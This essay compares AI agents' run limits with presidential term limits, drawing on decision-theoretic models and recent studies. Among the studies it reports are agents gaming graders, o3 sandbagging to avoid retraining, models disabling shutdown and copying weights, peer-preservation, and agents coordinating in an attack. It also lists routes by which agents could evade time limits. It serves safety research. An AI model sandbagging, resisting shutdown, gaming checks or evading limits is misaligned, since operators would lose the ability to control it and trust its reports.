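A 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues has no final step. It multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for 35 percent of the same reward now if γ is 0.9, and 90 percent if γ is 0.99. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, agents tend to do better by keeping their options open. They also conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but only when γ is close to 1.

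The agent that can triple its output in ten steps shows why γ matters. If its run had no end, gaining resources would pay only when

3γ¹⁰ > 1

which means that γ must be above about 0.90. The agent has to value a reward ten steps away at more than a third of the same reward now. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that might resist human control. It finds that misaligned agents choose confrontation if they are far-sighted enough.

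Thorstad's main objection is that Turner and colleagues' theorems show that agents often have reason to avoid shutdown, but not that they would disempower humanity to do so. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He also challenges the way Turner and colleagues count states. In their model, shutdown is a single state, so few random goals favour it. Thorstad imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. In a simplified version, an agent can settle in any of five states, one of which is shutdown. With random goals, it prefers shutdown 20 percent of the time. If 100 Dreamland states replace shutdown, it prefers one of them 96 percent of the time. A sensible agent would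 presumably see little difference between shutdown and Dreamland, so we have to predict its choice from what it cares about rather than by counting states.

Tarsney agrees that the goals of real agents may be far from random, and he doesn't claim to have shown that advanced AI will be catastrophic. Both philosophers therefore allow that an agent's horizon may matter. To predict whether an agent will seek power, we would need to know facts about its goals, including their horizon.

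### The button and deals across time

AI safety researchers call an agent myopic if it cares only about the near future, such as its current episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online forum post, illustrates this with an imaginary button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode but takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should always press it. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for reward later, as a scheming model does.

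What an agent scores in one episode also depends on what the agent before it did:

| | The previous agent pressed | The previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Press** | −9 | 1 |
| **Refrain** | −10 | 0 |

Pressing adds 1 point in either column. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, and if they all refrain, each gets 0. Every agent after the first would therefore gain 9 points from an agreement to refrain.

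An agent can't bargain with a predecessor that has already finished, but the post argues that it may not need to. If successive agents reason in nearly the same way, each can treat its own decision as evidence about what the previous one decided. An agent that refrains can infer that its predecessor probably refrained too, which implies a higher score in the current episode. Even without caring about the future, such an agent will prefer to refrain if doing so adds more than 10 percentage points to its estimate of the chance that its predecessor refrained.

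An agent that considers only what its choice will cause would still press, because it cannot change what its predecessor did. Philosophers disagree about which way of deciding is rational, and it is unclear which a trained model would use.

Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, including the agent that presses it if that step has passed. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that step 1,000 has passed won't press the button, purely to protect its own score. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might likewise behave as if it cared about both.

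*Non-myopia stories* points out that training should discourage deals of this kind, because an agent that refrains scores one point less in that episode than it could have. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with basic policy gradients support this. This protection doesn't cover deals that raise the score in training, or choices a model makes after training.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that always refuse such deals, using what it calls a "dumb decision theory". These agents would never cooperate with copies of themselves and would always assume they know which step they are at. But an agent might do better by changing how it makes decisions, so developers would also have to keep it from modifying itself or building a different kind of agent.

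Even an agent that reliably presses the button could do harm within its episode. For instance, a myopic agent that wants its overseer's approval has a reason to manipulate the overseer into approving.

### Agents that can run out of chances

How long some agents run depends on how well they do. A trading program may stop when it runs out of money, and a user may close a conversation after too many bad answers. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse such agents mathematically in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Each agent tries to maximise its total reward over a set number of steps. It has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop if the budget reaches zero.

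Forced termination changes how the agent treats losses, because an agent with a budget of 10 can lose only 10, even if its action does 100 units of damage. In one example, an AI assistant chooses between three answers, and its budget represents the user's remaining goodwill.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average that counts for the agent, with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
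| Give a moderate answer | 90 percent +10, 10 percent −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95 percent +10, 5 percent −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user. But if only one round is left, the assistant chooses the very detailed answer and risks a disaster, because the conversation will end before most of the loss counts against the assistant.

With many rounds left, the assistant becomes cautious instead. Suppose later rounds are worth V to it, whichever answer keeps the conversation going. Asking for more detail always does this, while the very detailed answer does so 95 percent of the time. Asking is then better when

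1 + V > 9 + 0.95V

which means that V must be above 160. In the full model, a good answer also builds up goodwill for later, so the switch takes longer. The assistant stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. It then wastes the user's time with safe questions until it has enough goodwill to give the moderate answer.

The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that calculates perfectly, and it leaves out how real agents learn. But the basic mechanism only requires that the agent not count losses after its end. A short horizon may remove the reason to gather power for later and still leave the agent with a reason to gamble when it has little left to lose.

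Larger penalties don't solve this problem. Raising the loss in the example from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing for an assistant that can lose only 10. Developers could instead raise the reward for the safe action. With one round left, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 units, rather than the current 1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also calculate how much longer an agent's horizon would have to be before it chose the safer action. But a longer horizon makes survival more valuable to the agent, which gives it more reason to resist the people responsible for stopping it.

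## What do current AI agents do with a time limit?

Current AI agents usually stop at or before their time limit, and many leave much of it unused. In a few cases agents have run past a limit or lengthened one, but clumsiness or unclear instructions explain these cases at least as well as a wish for more time. The agents' general compliance is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because hardly any of them could change their limits.

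### Long engineering tasks

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks included designing an electric aircraft and teaching a small language model chess tactics. No task had a pass mark. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 was an estimate of the best achievable result, so an agent could nearly always do better by continuing to work.

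Each model tried every task eight times, which made 2,912 runs. In 91 percent of them, the run ended with the agent's own final submission. The models differed widely in how much of the limit they used:

| Model | Share of the time limit used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95 percent | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 percent | 41.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 86 percent | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75 percent | 41.6 |
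| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65 percent | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 percent | 12.4 |
| Inkling | 8 percent | 1.1 |

Six of the models also worked under shorter limits, from half the usual time down to 1/128 of it, which is less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. OpenAI's two GPT models worked almost to the end of every limit. Anthropic's two Claude models each used about the same share of every limit, 82 to 88 percent for Fable 5.2 and 60 to 75 percent for Opus 5.5. The Claude models seem to have planned the work to fit the time, because if they had stopped when the work was finished, they should have used a far larger share of a short limit than of a long one.

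To check this, Cole and colleagues changed only the time limit they stated to Opus. When Opus believed it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft and 7.1 points higher on a storm-surge forecasting task. Yet most of its eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. With a four-hour limit, it often stopped work on the aircraft after about one hour. The longer limit evidently led Opus to attempt more, even though it didn't need the extra hours. GLM-5.3, another of the models, spent the same time on the aircraft and got the same score whether it believed it had eight hours or sixteen.

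On two tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last quarter, and another hour in a new run added half a point. An agent near the end of such a task has little to gain from an extension. But Opus scored 10.8 points higher on the aircraft task when it knew from the start that it had sixteen hours instead of eight, so extra time may help an agent much more if it can plan for it.

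Some agents did break the rules to raise their scores. Cole and colleagues found that agents tried to get a score without doing the engineering in 38 runs, or 1.3 percent. In one, Inkling edited a tool to hide changes it had made outside the permitted files. In another, Sol tried to guess the random numbers behind the hidden test cases. The examples they discuss involve graders, hidden answers and shortcuts in the tasks, and in none of them did an agent try to lengthen the run.

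### Unspent budgets

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more striking case of agents leaving resources unused. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, and full access to a computer and the internet to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results and firmly rejected both.

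Both agents could monitor their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use whatever remained. Each finished with more than half its credit unspent, and one stopped seven hours early. They had AI systems review their drafts through dozens of revisions and never got a recommendation to accept, so they had no reason to think the work was good enough. They responded to the reviews mostly by adding caveats to weak findings. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

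An agent with a strong drive to gather and use resources would probably not have behaved this way. But Kirgis and colleagues attribute the early finish to poor awareness of time and money, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failings. They also note that GPT-5.5 needed prompting to continue in another benchmark, PostTrainBench. If agents leave time unused because they can't find a use for it, better agents may find one and then seek more time.

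### Can agents keep time?

An agent can plan around a limit only if it can tell how much time has passed. Language models have no internal clock, so they have to infer this from timestamps, tool outputs and other clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested how well three agents do this on 222 tasks, from science questions to automated research. They asked each agent to work on a task for a full stated period, and tried three different periods per task. Across all tasks, the periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

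| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5 percent of the requested time | 4 percent | 39 percent | 63 percent |
| Stopped early | 55 percent | 13 percent | 3 percent |
| Ran late | 41 percent | 48 percent | 34 percent |
| Typical error | 2.9 times too long or too short | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in running time when asked to work 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

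Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran late on 79 percent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 percent of the longest. In one run, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. Someone who saw only the finishing time might think it ran over deliberately.

The requested time had more effect on how long Fable worked when the task was open-ended. On one programming problem where it could always improve the solution, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150. It used between 30 and 41 percent of the requested time in each case, which resembles how the Claude models behaved in OWE-Bench.

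Agents that worked for the full time didn't always use it productively. Among 158 Astra runs with readable, timestamped records, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish in 14 and rechecked earlier work in 74. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, all three agents scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest. An agent that sleeps until the hour is up does so because the user asked it to use the full time, so a long run is poor evidence that an agent wants to keep running.

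The agents were also poor at forecasting how long a task would take them. All three gave a median estimate of 15 minutes, but when no duration was requested, the median run took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. They were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, as long as the record contained timestamps. Sol's typical error was then only 7 percent, but it was wrong by a factor of more than five when the timestamps and other clues were removed.

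An agent that misjudges time this badly is unlikely to carry out a careful plan to extend its run, though most working environments are full of timestamps. Astra's results suggest that agents are getting better at judging time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that an agent that keeps time well is easier to direct but also better able to investigate its own limits. They cite a public investigation of agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that agents also thought to be OpenAI's had traded answers on a timed test. Knowing when a run will end would help an agent that wanted to prolong it, but also one that only wanted to submit on time.

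### Lengthening a limit or running past it

The best-known case of an AI agent giving itself more time dates from August 2024. The Japanese company Sakana AI had built the AI Scientist, a system that came up with research ideas, wrote code to test them and wrote up the results. Sakana reported that when an experiment hit a time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit, though it could have made the experiment faster. The company described this as the AI Scientist modifying its own code, and many people took it as an early sign of an AI escaping its constraints.

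A critic who examined the published code gave a much more mundane explanation. The AI Scientist repeatedly edited one file, which contained the experiment, while a separate program ran that file and controlled the process. In Sakana's screenshot, the time limit appears to be part of the experiment file, which the system had been told to edit. The published instructions didn't mention the time limit. The screenshot seems to come from an earlier version of the software, so the critic couldn't rule out that the earlier instructions were different.

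On this account, the AI Scientist gained time beyond the original limit, but the time was for an experiment and it was allowed to change the limit. It was like a researcher who books a laboratory for longer because a test is running slowly. The case shows that an agent may treat a time limit like any other line of code unless told otherwise. It provides little evidence about whether the agent would break an explicit rule or wanted to run longer itself.

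Agents in a later study did exceed explicit limits, though the limits were on token use rather than time. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models repetitive jobs with millions of items, such as judging whether a product matched a shopper's search. Each agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. This was far too little to consider every item separately, so the agent had to build something more efficient, such as a program or a small model.

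In 21 of 60 runs, the agent used up its tokens and the controlling software stopped it. Eight of those agents had not yet delivered any answers. They could check their remaining budget at any time, and they had clear instructions that running out would end the run. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor its budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples one at a time and soon used up the budget.

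Sonthalia and colleagues attribute these failures to poor budget tracking. This is the natural explanation, because an agent that ran out of budget before delivering its answers lost all its work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, stopping with 99 percent of its budget left because it saw the first 49 lines of a file that had millions and concluded that there were only 49 items.

The 21 runs were then repeated with the budget still stated but no longer enforced. Some results improved greatly. On a task of detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1, Opus 5's average rose from 0.71 to 0.93. This suggests some agents kept working past the stated budget when nothing stopped them, though part of the change could be luck because each repeat was a fresh run. The scores don't show whether these agents failed to notice the limit or noticed it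 and carried on. It would help to know how often an agent checked its balance, found nothing left, and continued.

### Do models care about what happens after the episode?

An agent that cares about what happens after its episode has a stronger motive to seek more time. The main experimental evidence for such preferences comes from tests of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran these tests on several models in 2024, and in 2025 worked with OpenAI on a more detailed study that included the company's o3 model.

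In the test, a model had to answer arithmetic questions after reading documentation stating that if it scored above 50 percent, its developers would not deploy it and would train it to forget arithmetic. Both consequences would come after the test, so a model that cared only about doing well on the test would ignore them. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, among others, sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Apollo's researchers varied the wording of the test and concluded that following instructions could not fully explain this.

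Another possible explanation is that the models were trying to help. The standard version of the test began by telling the model that the users wanted to see whether they could deploy it. A model might infer that they hoped to deploy it and that a low score would let them. Another group of researchers tested this explanation on o3 and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one version, they removed the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the passage about consequences as for developers only. In another, they moved the consequences to a log of past changes, with a note that models were not supposed to see them during testing. Sandbagging disappeared in both versions. The researchers were fairly confident that R1 had misunderstood what the users wanted, but less sure about o3 because they couldn't see its full reasoning.

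One of the authors of the 2025 study replied with further results for o3, including prompts that did not mention deployment:

| Prompt | Consequence of a high score | Fall in o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | No deployment, and loss of arithmetic knowledge | 10.6 points |
| Describes a test of capabilities | No deployment, and loss of arithmetic knowledge | 9.9 points |
| Describes a test of capabilities | Developers use a better model | 6.5 points |
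| Describes a test and asks for maximum performance | No deployment | 5.1 points |
| Describes a test and asks for maximum performance | Loss of arithmetic knowledge | 14.4 points |
| Any of seven wordings | Lost points, an updated spreadsheet, or a change in European regulation | No significant fall |

If o3 had taken any stated threshold as a hint to score below it, it should have done so when the consequence was an updated spreadsheet, but it underperformed only when a high score would affect the model itself. The critics accepted that these results answered their objection about the deployment sentence. The results don't explain, however, why the sandbagging disappeared in the two rewritten versions. The study's author thought that changing enough wording can make almost any misbehaviour disappear, and that the label "for developers only" might work as an instruction to ignore the consequences.

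The author claimed only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's sandbagging. The evidence supports this fairly well, but it doesn't carry over to R1 or show how strong the preference is. Sceptics also make a broader argument from everyday behaviour. A model with a long-term preference for completing tasks would try to get more of them, for instance by persuading users to assign it extra work, and current models seldom do. Their goal mostly seems to be to carry out the instructions they have been given. This is an informal observation, though, and a model might have a weak long-term preference that affects its behaviour only when something threatens it.

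Even a genuine preference of this kind is different from wanting to run longer. If o3 gave wrong answers to avoid losing its arithmetic ability, later instances of the model benefited, but the instance that took the test still ended when the test did.

### A direct test of extension

Most of these studies measure how agents use the time they have. If agents can't extend their runs, a study can't distinguish those that would from those that wouldn't. The agents in AgentTime could run late, but they had a requested duration rather than a limit, and many misjudged the time. Tests of whether agents resist shutdown mid-task measure a different behaviour, since an agent may resist only to finish by its original deadline.

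A direct test could use an open-ended task like the aircraft design, with a two-hour limit and a visible clock. Agents would learn at the start whether they could get two more hours, because OWE-Bench suggests that extra time is worth more to an agent that can plan for it. The experimenters would vary three things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| The goal | The best design at the two-hour mark; the best design when the run ends; a design that meets a set standard, however long it takes |
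| Control over the limit | None; a person who can grant more time; a setting the agent may change; a setting the agent has instructions to leave alone |
| The cost of asking for time or changing the setting | Nothing; 10 minutes of work; 30 minutes of work |

The cost doesn't apply when the agent has no control over the limit, so there are 30 combinations, ten for each goal.

With the first goal, the experimenters would copy the design after two hours and score only that copy, and the agent would know this. More time would not help with the task, so an agent that understood the rules and still sought an extension would have some other reason to keep running. With the second goal, seeking more time could be a sensible way to do what the user asked, so asking a person for it would not be concerning, but changing the forbidden setting would be concerning whatever the goal.

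Varying how long a request takes would help to show whether an agent weighs the benefit of more time against the time spent asking. Suppose two more hours would add 10 points to the design, and a 10-minute request loses the agent 1 point. With the second goal, asking is worthwhile if the chance of approval is above 10 percent. If a request takes 30 minutes and loses 4 points, the chance has to be above 40 percent. An agent that asks equally often in both cases may just be asking out of habit.

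The dispute over sandbagging suggests two safeguards. The first is to include a decoy setting, such as one that renames a log file, alongside the setting for the time limit. If agents told to leave both settings alone change them equally often, they are probably careless or curious and have no particular interest in time. The second is to word the rule about the limit in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one ambiguous sentence.

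In a further version, the agent could choose whether to give the extra two hours to itself or to a fresh instance of the same model with its notes. An agent that cares only about the design should choose whichever is likely to do better. If it regularly chose itself despite good evidence that the fresh instance would produce a better design, that would suggest that it values its own continuation.

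The test would need many runs, because attempts to extend the time limit may be rare. If none of 40 agents changed a forbidden setting, the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent. If agents made such attempts in 1.3 percent of runs, the rate of rule-breaking in OWE-Bench, the experimenters would need about 230 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Agents might also behave better if they recognised the test, so it would have to look like ordinary work.

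Developers could repeat the experiment on a model before and after training it on longer tasks. If Carlsmith is right that such training makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, and those goals give the model a reason to keep running, then after the training the model should try more often to get extra time, including when that time can't improve the result.

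## Where does the comparison between presidents and AI agents hold, and where does it fail?

A single AI agent that runs briefly on somebody else's computer should be easier to limit than a president. This advantage shrinks when later instances can continue its work, and companies have commercial reasons to build agents whose work carries over.

### Life after the limit

A president who leaves office at 60 may live another 25 years, with time to enjoy honours, fear prosecution or watch a successor undo their programme. An AI instance may have no comparable life after its term. If it cares only about results up to a fixed time, it gains nothing from running past that time, so under the same decision rule as the leader it has no reason to seek an extension.

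This could be the biggest difference in favour of AI agents, but it is also the least certain. Nobody can reliably measure a model's horizon, and the sandbagging tests on o3 gave some evidence that a model may care what happens to it after a test.

An agent also has no wealth to protect and does not face prison, so it lacks some of the motives that Baturo found most important for presidents. But this also means that an agent with a long horizon has less to deter it from trying to stay. If it fails, it loses only a run that was about to end anyway, while a president who fails may lose a pension, a reputation or even liberty.

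Suppose staying is worth 100 to such an agent, an orderly end is worth 0 and a failed attempt is worth −5. Under the decision rule, the agent would try to stay if its chance of success were above 5/105, or about 5 percent, compared with 43 percent for the president in the earlier starting case. Developers could raise the agent's threshold by retraining any model they catch trying to stay, since an agent with long-term goals would want to keep those goals unchanged. The lack of personal stakes therefore makes an agent with a short horizon easier to hold to a time limit than a president, but may make one with a long horizon harder.

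### Who enforces the limit

Enforcing a president's term limit takes many people, but one operator can end an agent's run. The agent has no soldiers or judges of its own, and a timer on a separate machine can stop it without anyone having to notice a breach. If the agent can't reach the timer, the operator has a large and fairly certain advantage over the people who enforce term limits.

The advantage depends on keeping the agent away from the shutdown controls. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which all eight acted to protect themselves or another model from shutdown. Some changed system settings to disable the shutdown process, and some tried to copy a model's weights elsewhere. The researchers staged these situations, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the results show that such behaviour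 is possible but not how common it is in ordinary work. If an agent did copy itself onto computers that its operator didn't control, stopping it might again require many people to act together.

The operator must also want to enforce the limit. A company that sets a two-hour limit usually profits from the agent's work. It doesn't need approval from a legislature or a court, so it can easily enforce the limit, extend it to four hours, or abandon it.

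Presidents face rivals who want their job, and these rivals kept Mexico's term limit in place for decades. AI instances have no similar reason to enforce one another's limits, because a new instance can start without an old one stopping. Developers could use one AI to monitor another, but *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models protected another model after merely learning about their past interactions with it. They did this even when the other model had been uncooperative, though more often when it had been cooperative. Without rivals, agents are probably harder to limit than presidents, but developers can at least choose a monitor with different weights and test it.

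### Speed and visibility

Protesters can stop a president partly because amending a constitution is slow and public. An agent can change a setting or start another program in seconds, on a computer the public never sees. Protesters are very unlikely to react in time, so the public is almost certainly a weaker check on AI agents than on presidents.

An operator can observe an AI agent much more closely than the public can observe a president. Presidents can discuss their plans in private, but an operator can record every command that an agent sends. These records help only if someone examines them. If 100 agents each take 10 actions a minute, they take 60,000 actions an hour. A person who checks one action every five seconds can review 720 an hour, or 1.2 percent. Companies will therefore need automated monitors for most of this work, and those monitors have to be trustworthy.

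A time limit needs less monitoring than most other rules. Checking whether an agent has run for more than two hours takes only a clock, not the judgement needed to decide whether it has misled a customer. The clear line that helps citizens defend a term limit also makes it possible to enforce an agent's limit automatically.

### Testing before trust

For short tasks, AI agents are clearly easier to hold to a time limit than presidents, because developers can test them repeatedly. They can run the same weights 1,000 times, give the agent a chance to extend its run, and change one detail at a time to see how often it still stops on schedule. Voters can't test a presidency this way, so they have to rely on a candidate's past conduct, usually in jobs with much less power.

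AI agents run in far more instances than there are presidents, which offsets some of this advantage. If an agent never tries to extend its time limit in 1,000 test runs, the true rate of attempts is probably below 0.3 percent. That rate would be reassuring in a country that chooses a president every five years, but a company that runs the model a million times could still see as many as 3,000 attempts.

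Testing also becomes harder as episodes get longer. One machine can finish a thousand ten-minute runs in about a week, but year-long runs take at least a year no matter how many machines the developer has. By then, a newer model will probably have replaced the one being tested.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The company notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

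### The next instance as a placeholder

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* calls governing through a stand-in the "faithful agent strategy". The strategy usually fails, and the stand-in's loyalty is hard to guarantee once they hold the office. A later AI instance with the same weights, by contrast, has no separate career or supporters. If the earlier instance had a goal that extends beyond its episode, the later one may well share it. This strategy could therefore be the easiest one for an AI, even though it is the least successful for presidents.

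Two copies of an AI agent can have the same weights but different aims, as when each tries to get the highest score on its own test. If both aim to raise a certain company's profits, the first can help the second by leaving it money or information. The placeholder route therefore works most naturally when the goal is an outcome in the world that any instance can advance.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's idea of itself affects how it treats copies and successors. They trained separate versions of each of five openly available models to use "I" for one of five things: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was and what would end it. The answers contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. Hao and Ho then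 asked the models to choose between fixed options in hypothetical situations.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Increase in refusals when someone proposes to end or replace it | Says an identical copy is "me" | Trains its successor as its own continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | n/a | Under 1 percent | 4 percent |
| Its weights | 45 points | 70 percent | 11 percent |
| Its running instance | 52 points | 0 percent | 10 percent |
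| Its model family | 27 points | 39 percent | 48 percent |
| Its goal | 8 points | 80 percent | 44 percent |
| Its preferences | 24 points | 83 percent | 43 percent |

The models that identified with the running instance resembled a president who wants to stay in office. They approved a shutdown only 11 percent of the time, even when an identical copy would take over the work, but in 86 percent of answers they left the successor to follow the operator. The models that identified with their goal resembled a party that changes its leader and carries on. They approved the same shutdown 95 percent of the time, but often built the successor as a continuation of themselves. A time limit on each run would work against the first kind of model but have little effect on the second.

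If developers teach a model that it is only the present run, it might become less interested in shaping its successors but more likely to resist the end of that run. Hao and Ho point out that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models don't specify what "I" refers to, so other parts of training may settle the question by accident.

The untrained models left decisions about their successor to the operator in 96 percent of answers, but this doesn't show that they were indifferent to what the successor would want. In another scenario without that option, they kept their own preferences in the successor about 98 percent of the time. A model can also share a goal with a copy without calling the copy "me".

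These results are all choices in imaginary situations. The models had no tools and could not build or protect anything, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The study gives some evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's answers about how it would treat its successors, but it does not establish that any current agent would use a successor to evade a limit.

### Memory and many instances

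An agent whose goals end with its episode has no reason of its own to pass a project on to the next instance, but its users often have reasons to want this. They may want the next instance to know what has already failed, which customers prefer which format, or how much of a long job is done. Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool* describes files that persist between sessions and that Claude, the company's AI model, can create, read, update and delete.

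These files can turn a strict limit into a minor delay. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and each instance may run for one hour. Without memory, no instance can get past the first hour's work. With memory, each instance might spend five minutes reading the notes and five minutes updating them, leaving 50 minutes for the job. The job then takes 120 instances and 120 hours, only 20 percent longer than it would without the limit, even though every instance stops on time.

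Presidents also leave behind laws, debts and officials who owe them their jobs. A new president may need years to replace those officials, whereas an operator can delete an agent's notes before its next run. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove an entry. An agent with memory is harder to limit than one that starts afresh, but its memory is easier to inspect and undo than a president's network of loyalists. How much this protects against harm depends on whether anyone checks the notes and could recognise a harmful plan among thousands of ordinary ones.

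Normally only one person at a time holds a presidency, but an operator can run many instances of an agent at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that separate OpenAI agents coordinated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that one agent became another's designated successor.

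When agents can communicate, a limit on each one does not limit the group. Suppose each instance may run for eight hours and a new one starts every hour. After the first day, eight instances are always running, and each new instance can learn from seven others before any of them stops. The group can continue indefinitely without any instance exceeding its limit. Mexico's ruling party kept the presidency for decades in much the same way. Agents that run as many communicating instances are almost certainly harder to limit than presidents, although separating the instances properly would remove much of the difference.

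### Users who want longer runs

Supporters of a popular president sometimes ask for the term limit to be removed. In Rwanda, petitions helped start an amendment that could keep Paul Kagame in power for a total of 35 years, according to Defense One (2020). AI agents have also gained longer runs and more memory since 2025, because users want both and developers are competing to provide them.

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Before then, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it had used only the details a user asked it to remember. That autumn, Anthropic introduced tools for carrying information from one agent session to the next, and advertised them for work that would "extend beyond any fixed limit".

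OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) announced a coding model built for long jobs. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When this window is nearly full, Codex-Max condenses the history of the job, keeping the most important parts, and continues in a fresh window. It repeats this until the job is finished. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

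OpenAI's later guide, *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (2026), explains how to keep an agent coherent through long work and says that users of GPT-5.3-Codex can correct the agent partway through without losing its progress. Anthropic's Managed Agents, which run on the company's own infrastructure, can learn from every session and share what they learn with one another. Anthropic quotes one customer, Rakuten, as reporting 97 percent fewer first-attempt errors and 27 percent lower costs. Savings close to this size would be a strong reason to want agents that remember, although companies choose their happiest customers for announcements.

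Individual users disagree about whether they want AI memory. In *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one person wanted a way to continue a conversation after it reached its limit. Another, in the Czech Republic, would have paid for a subscription to get the new memory, but it wasn't available there. Others saw memory as a drawback and asked for an easier way to turn it off. We can't tell from a few posts which view is more common.

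Meeting the demand for a longer presidency requires different people's agreement than meeting the demand for longer AI agent runs. Kagame's supporters had to get Rwanda's constitution amended, whereas a developer can lengthen an agent's runs through a software update, without anyone evading a limit. A researcher who counted only agents' own attempts to extend their runs, as Versteeg and colleagues counted presidents' attempts to extend their terms, would miss these updates.

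Commercial demand therefore makes time limits harder to maintain. The product announcements clearly show a move toward longer runs, but they don't show that longer runs have made agents want more time. Users can still turn off ChatGPT's memory, and operators can return to shorter runs. But both become harder once a business has organised its work around agents that run overnight and keep a memory of past mistakes.

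### The five routes

Each route presidents have used since 2000 can be compared with something an AI agent might do. "Observed" in the table means that something similar has happened, including in tests and ordinary products. It does not mean that an agent did it to stay longer.

| Presidents' route | Closest AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | An agent changes the setting that will stop it, or persuades a person to change it | Observed in tests, where models changed shutdown settings |
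| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | A fresh context window opens and the same job continues | Observed as a product feature |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | An independent body rules that the limit doesn't apply to the agent | Without a counterpart |
| Installing a controlled placeholder | An agent passes its project to a later instance or helps to train its successor | Observed in part, through handovers between agents; plausible as deliberate evasion |
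| Delaying elections | An agent whose run ends when it finishes the task puts off finishing | Plausible |

The AI Scientist's longer time limit applied to an experiment rather than to the agent's own run, so it only loosely resembles an amendment to a president's term limit. A closer match would be an agent that changed the limit on its own run after being told to leave it alone.

Codex-Max routinely continues a job when its context window restarts, much as Evo Morales stayed in office when Bolivia restarted the count of his terms under a new constitution. This is not evasion by Codex-Max, because the user has asked for the job and wants it finished. But an operator who wants to limit how long an agent can pursue a project has to count time or text across all the windows, because a separate limit on each window would start from zero every time.

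AI agents have no real counterpart to a president's use of the courts to escape a term limit, because the operator who wrote an agent's limit can say what it means. Daniel Ortega needed a court ruling that officials and voters would accept. An agent might argue that "stop after two hours" excludes time spent waiting, but nobody has to accept that reading. If companies let an automated system decide which agents may continue, an agent could win an extension by persuading that system, much as a president can from a cooperative court.

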